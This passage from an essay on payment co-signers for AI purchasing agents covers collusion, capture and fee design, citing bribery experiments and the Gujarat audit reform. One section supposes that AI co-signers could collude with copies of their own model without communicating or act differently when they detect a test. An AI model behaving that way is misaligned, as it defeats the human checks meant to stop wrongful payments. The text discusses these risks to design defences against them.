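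These experiments give good reason to doubt that a second signature doubles the price of a bribe when the signers know each other, and they support Schrock's warning that a quorum can't rule out collusion. They don't show that an outside co-signer would make theft more common, because the sums were small and nobody worked for a separate firm with a licence to lose. Given the risk of collusion, the controller and the co-signer should decide without consulting each other. An honest controller then can't warn the co-signer directly about a suspicious supplier, but can send the evidence to the bank, which can pass it to everyone who reviews payments to that supplier.

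The signers' consciences are unlikely to do much to protect a victim outside the deal. *An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999), which introduced the game that several of these studies build on, found that harm to other people had no apparent effect on bribery.

### When the co-signer is an AI

An AI co-signer has no more use for money, and no more to lose, than the agent it checks, so bribes and fines may not influence it. In the formula, *S* therefore has to come from the company that runs the software and from its employees. If an engineer can change the software's rules for a single payment, a thief can offer that engineer the same bribe as a human reviewer.

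Software also has some advantages over a human signer. It has no debts that a thief could exploit. The bank can have it start each review with no memory of earlier ones, which prevents relationships like those that developed over ten rounds in Schikora's experiment. And a tester can put it through the same situation thousands of times with small changes, which is impossible with a person.

Two AI systems might favour each other for reasons of their own, and copies of one model are the most obvious candidates. A copy that reviews another copy's payment may share its mistakes, which is not collusion. But it may also recognise the other's style, or have picked up in training some goal that both would serve by approving. Such copies might not need to communicate, because each could expect the other to reason as it does. They might therefore never make the first approach that a human conspiracy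 normally requires and that investigators look for.

Separating an agent from its co-signer may not be enough, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face break-in, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated. The two also need some channel so that the agent can submit its request. The bank can narrow that channel by passing on only the fields of a payment form and the original invoice, without the agent's explanation. The co-signer then loses context that would sometimes justify an unusual payment, so it will refuse more legitimate payments.

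A company can test a co-signer for favouritism by disguising who made each request. It plants wrong payments and tells the co-signer that half come from a copy of its own model and half from another developer's model. Suppose the co-signer approves 30 percent of the wrong payments attributed to the copy and 20 percent of those attributed to the other model. With 100 payments in each group, chance could easily produce that difference, but about 300 in each would usually be enough to detect it. The test misses favouritism based on the style of the requests unless the company also rewrites them, and it would miss favouritism in a co-signer that could tell it was being tested.

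Using a different developer's model for the co-signer is a sensible precaution, even though models from different developers still share many errors. But the company then has to send its payment records to a second AI supplier, and it may have to accept a weaker reviewer if the best model is already running the agent.

### How a co-signer drifts towards its client

Capture can begin with reasonable complaints. The automated co-signer in the running example refuses about 20 proper payments a day and approves one wrong payment. The company hears from 20 annoyed suppliers or employees, but it may not find out about the wrong payment for months, if ever. Nearly all the feedback it gives the co-signer will therefore be to refuse fewer payments.

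Suppose the co-signer loosens its rules, so that false refusals fall from 20 to 10 a day and the share of wrong payments it catches falls from 80 to 65 percent. If each false refusal costs $50 in delays and phone calls, the company saves $500 a day. But it loses another $1,500 a day to wrong payments, and that loss is much harder to see. Both sides could honestly believe the change is an improvement. An AI co-signer that learns from the company's corrections can drift in the same way without anyone deciding to loosen the rules.

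The co-signer's income also gives it a reason to approve. At $3 for each approved payment, this client is worth more than $700,000 a year, far more than a thief would offer for one approval. The client doesn't have to threaten to leave, because everyone at the co-signing firm knows it can. This matters most when the action harms someone else. If the company wants its agent to buy strangers' home addresses, the company and the co-signer both gain from approval, and the strangers have no say in who reviews the purchase.

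### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce this kind of dependence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a certified private auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Many of these were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

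Audit prices were so low that some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and factories said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Duflo and colleagues couldn't distinguish factories buying reports outright from auditors generally wanting to seem lenient to future clients, so the 29 percent probably includes both collusion and capture.

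They worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories in two industrial regions. About half of the factories, chosen at random, had to follow new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited factories of this type, so they weren't competing for the auditors' business.
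- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these *back-checks*. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at factories under the new rules than at the others. This is strong evidence that the rules changed auditors' behaviour, rather than the experiment simply attracting more honest firms. It also counts against the view, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to earlier psychological research, that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests cannot stay impartial.

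The factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly through cleaner waste water. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This was because the regulator seldom closed a factory or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding the limit, but did so or threatened to in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where someone was likely to act on them. A co-signer with a veto has an advantage because its refusal stops the payment by itself.

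The experiment introduced the rules together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old system after an unexpected back-check there. The researchers tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per factory, including factories' spending on pollution equipment, and the benefits at $7,300. They caution that two years may be too short to see problems such as back-checkers starting to collude with auditors.

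The regulator later adopted much of the package. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the four economists' research network, J-PAL, dates the reform to 2015 and says it requires random assignment. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines also require a second check of auditors' work, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* mentions a predetermined fee.

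### Credit ratings and Boeing

Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors did. Investors rely on them to judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, but the borrower that issues the bond usually chooses and pays the agency. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

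A study by Griffin and Tang, which they also cite, found a similar divide inside a single agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans that banks resell in slices. The team that monitored the ratings judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the size of the disagreement predicted later downgrades. Neither study's findings depend on anyone having taken a bribe. Both studies are observational, so other differences between the agencies or teams could explain part of the gap, but the pattern is what capture would produce. The second study gives a co-signing firm a reason to separate the people who sell the service from the people who review payments.

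In 2008, the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to require issuers to pay for ratings upfront. An agency that gets its fee before giving its opinion has less reason to please the issuer with that rating. But the issuer can still choose a different agency next time, so the agreement left the main source of the conflict of interest in place.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of having a reviewer work for the company under review. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. It has good reasons, since those engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA would need a far larger staff to replace them. But Boeing employed the engineers who reviewed the 737 MAX. In 2018 and 2019, two of these aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software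 reacted to false readings from a single sensor.

A congressional investigation in 2020 found that some employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on safety concerns. It also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure. But capture is only part of the explanation. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and they could have deceived an independent reviewer too.

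Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and by banning manufacturers from interfering with them. This kept the employees' knowledge while reducing the company's control over who does the job. The FAA also took back the final safety inspection of each new 737 MAX from Boeing in 2019. In September 2025 it began sharing this work with Boeing again for some aircraft, in alternating weeks. Comparing the two sets of records should reveal whether one side consistently finds fewer faults.

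### Who should choose, pay and re-check co-signers

These cases suggest four rules for co-signers. The costs below are for the purchasing agent's 20 large payments a day. They assume that a person reviews each payment for $50, that the company has 300 suppliers, and that confirming a supplier's account number costs $10.

| Rule | Cost to the company |
|---|---|
| The bank picks a co-signer at random for each payment from a roster of five firms | $15,000 at the start, for each firm to confirm every supplier's account number |
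| A common fund pays $55 for each review, whether the co-signer approves or refuses | $1,100 a day, with no chance to look for a lower price |
| Each firm leaves the roster after three years | $3,000 for every new firm's calls, and more mistakes while it learns |
| A separate body re-checks a fifth of the reviews and plants one wrong payment a day | About $300 a day |

Random selection matters most because it prevents co-signers from winning more work by being lenient and operators from choosing the most lenient firm. The five firms could save most of the $15,000 by sharing one supplier file, but then a single false entry would deceive all of them. A bank may also prefer lenient co-signers because refusals annoy its customers, so someone other than the bank should choose the firms on the roster.

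Another party that stands to lose from a wrong payment could choose the co-signer instead. For example, a lender that wants to stop a company from wasting borrowed money has a strong reason to hire a strict one. This arrangement needs no regulator or common fund, but the lender gains little when a proper payment goes through on time, so its co-signer will tend to refuse too much. Strangers whose addresses an agent wants to buy can't hire a co-signer, so a regulator would have to choose one for them.

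The co-signer's fee has to cover the work it promises. Gujarat's factories were paying about 60 percent of what a proper audit cost at a typical plant, which would be like paying $30 for a $50 review. A regulator can notice a fee that low without examining any decisions. The fee also shouldn't depend on the answer. *Bribery* (Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen, 2016) describes an experiment in which two people competed for a prize and could each bribe the referee. The bribes distorted the referee's judgement when the referee could keep only the winner's bribe. A co-signer that earns its fee only when it approves faces a similar temptation.

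Part of the fee should depend on accuracy, as it did in the second year of the Gujarat audit experiment. The accuracy measure has to count false refusals as well as missed errors, or a liable co-signer would do best by refusing everything. Someone also has to set and update the fee, and co-signing firms will lobby that person to raise it.

Rotation does little by itself. Gujarat already barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and 29 percent of readings were still false passes. Auditors who left one factory moved to another that also wanted a good report, so a reputation for leniency still helped them get work. When co-signers are selected at random for every payment, the three-year limit mostly guards against friendships between the firms on the roster and the staff who oversee them, so it is the first rule to drop if money is short.

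Re-checks need more adaptation than the other rules. Every factory emits a measurable amount of pollution, so each back-check in Gujarat tested the auditor. But most payments are proper, so repeating a review usually just confirms an approval that even a careless co-signer would have given. The company makes one wrong large payment every ten working days, and a co-signer that catches 80 percent of wrong payments misses one about every 50 working days. Re-checking a fifth of the reviews would find roughly one missed error a year.

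Planted payments show much sooner whether a co-signer has drifted. Over 60 working days, a co-signer that misses 20 percent of wrong payments should miss about 12 of the 60 planted ones, while one that has drifted to missing 45 percent should miss about 27. The repeated reviews can still show whether the co-signer made the checks it recorded, such as the call to the supplier's bank. The common fund should pay the body that does both, and that body should never compete for co-signing work.

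After the initial calls, the reviews and re-checks cost about $1,400 a day. The 20 large payments total at least $500,000, so at an error rate of 0.5 percent, about $2,500 a day is at risk. If the co-signers catch 80 percent of the errors, they save $2,000 a day, which covers their cost. If they catch only half, they save $1,250, and the company would lose less money without them.
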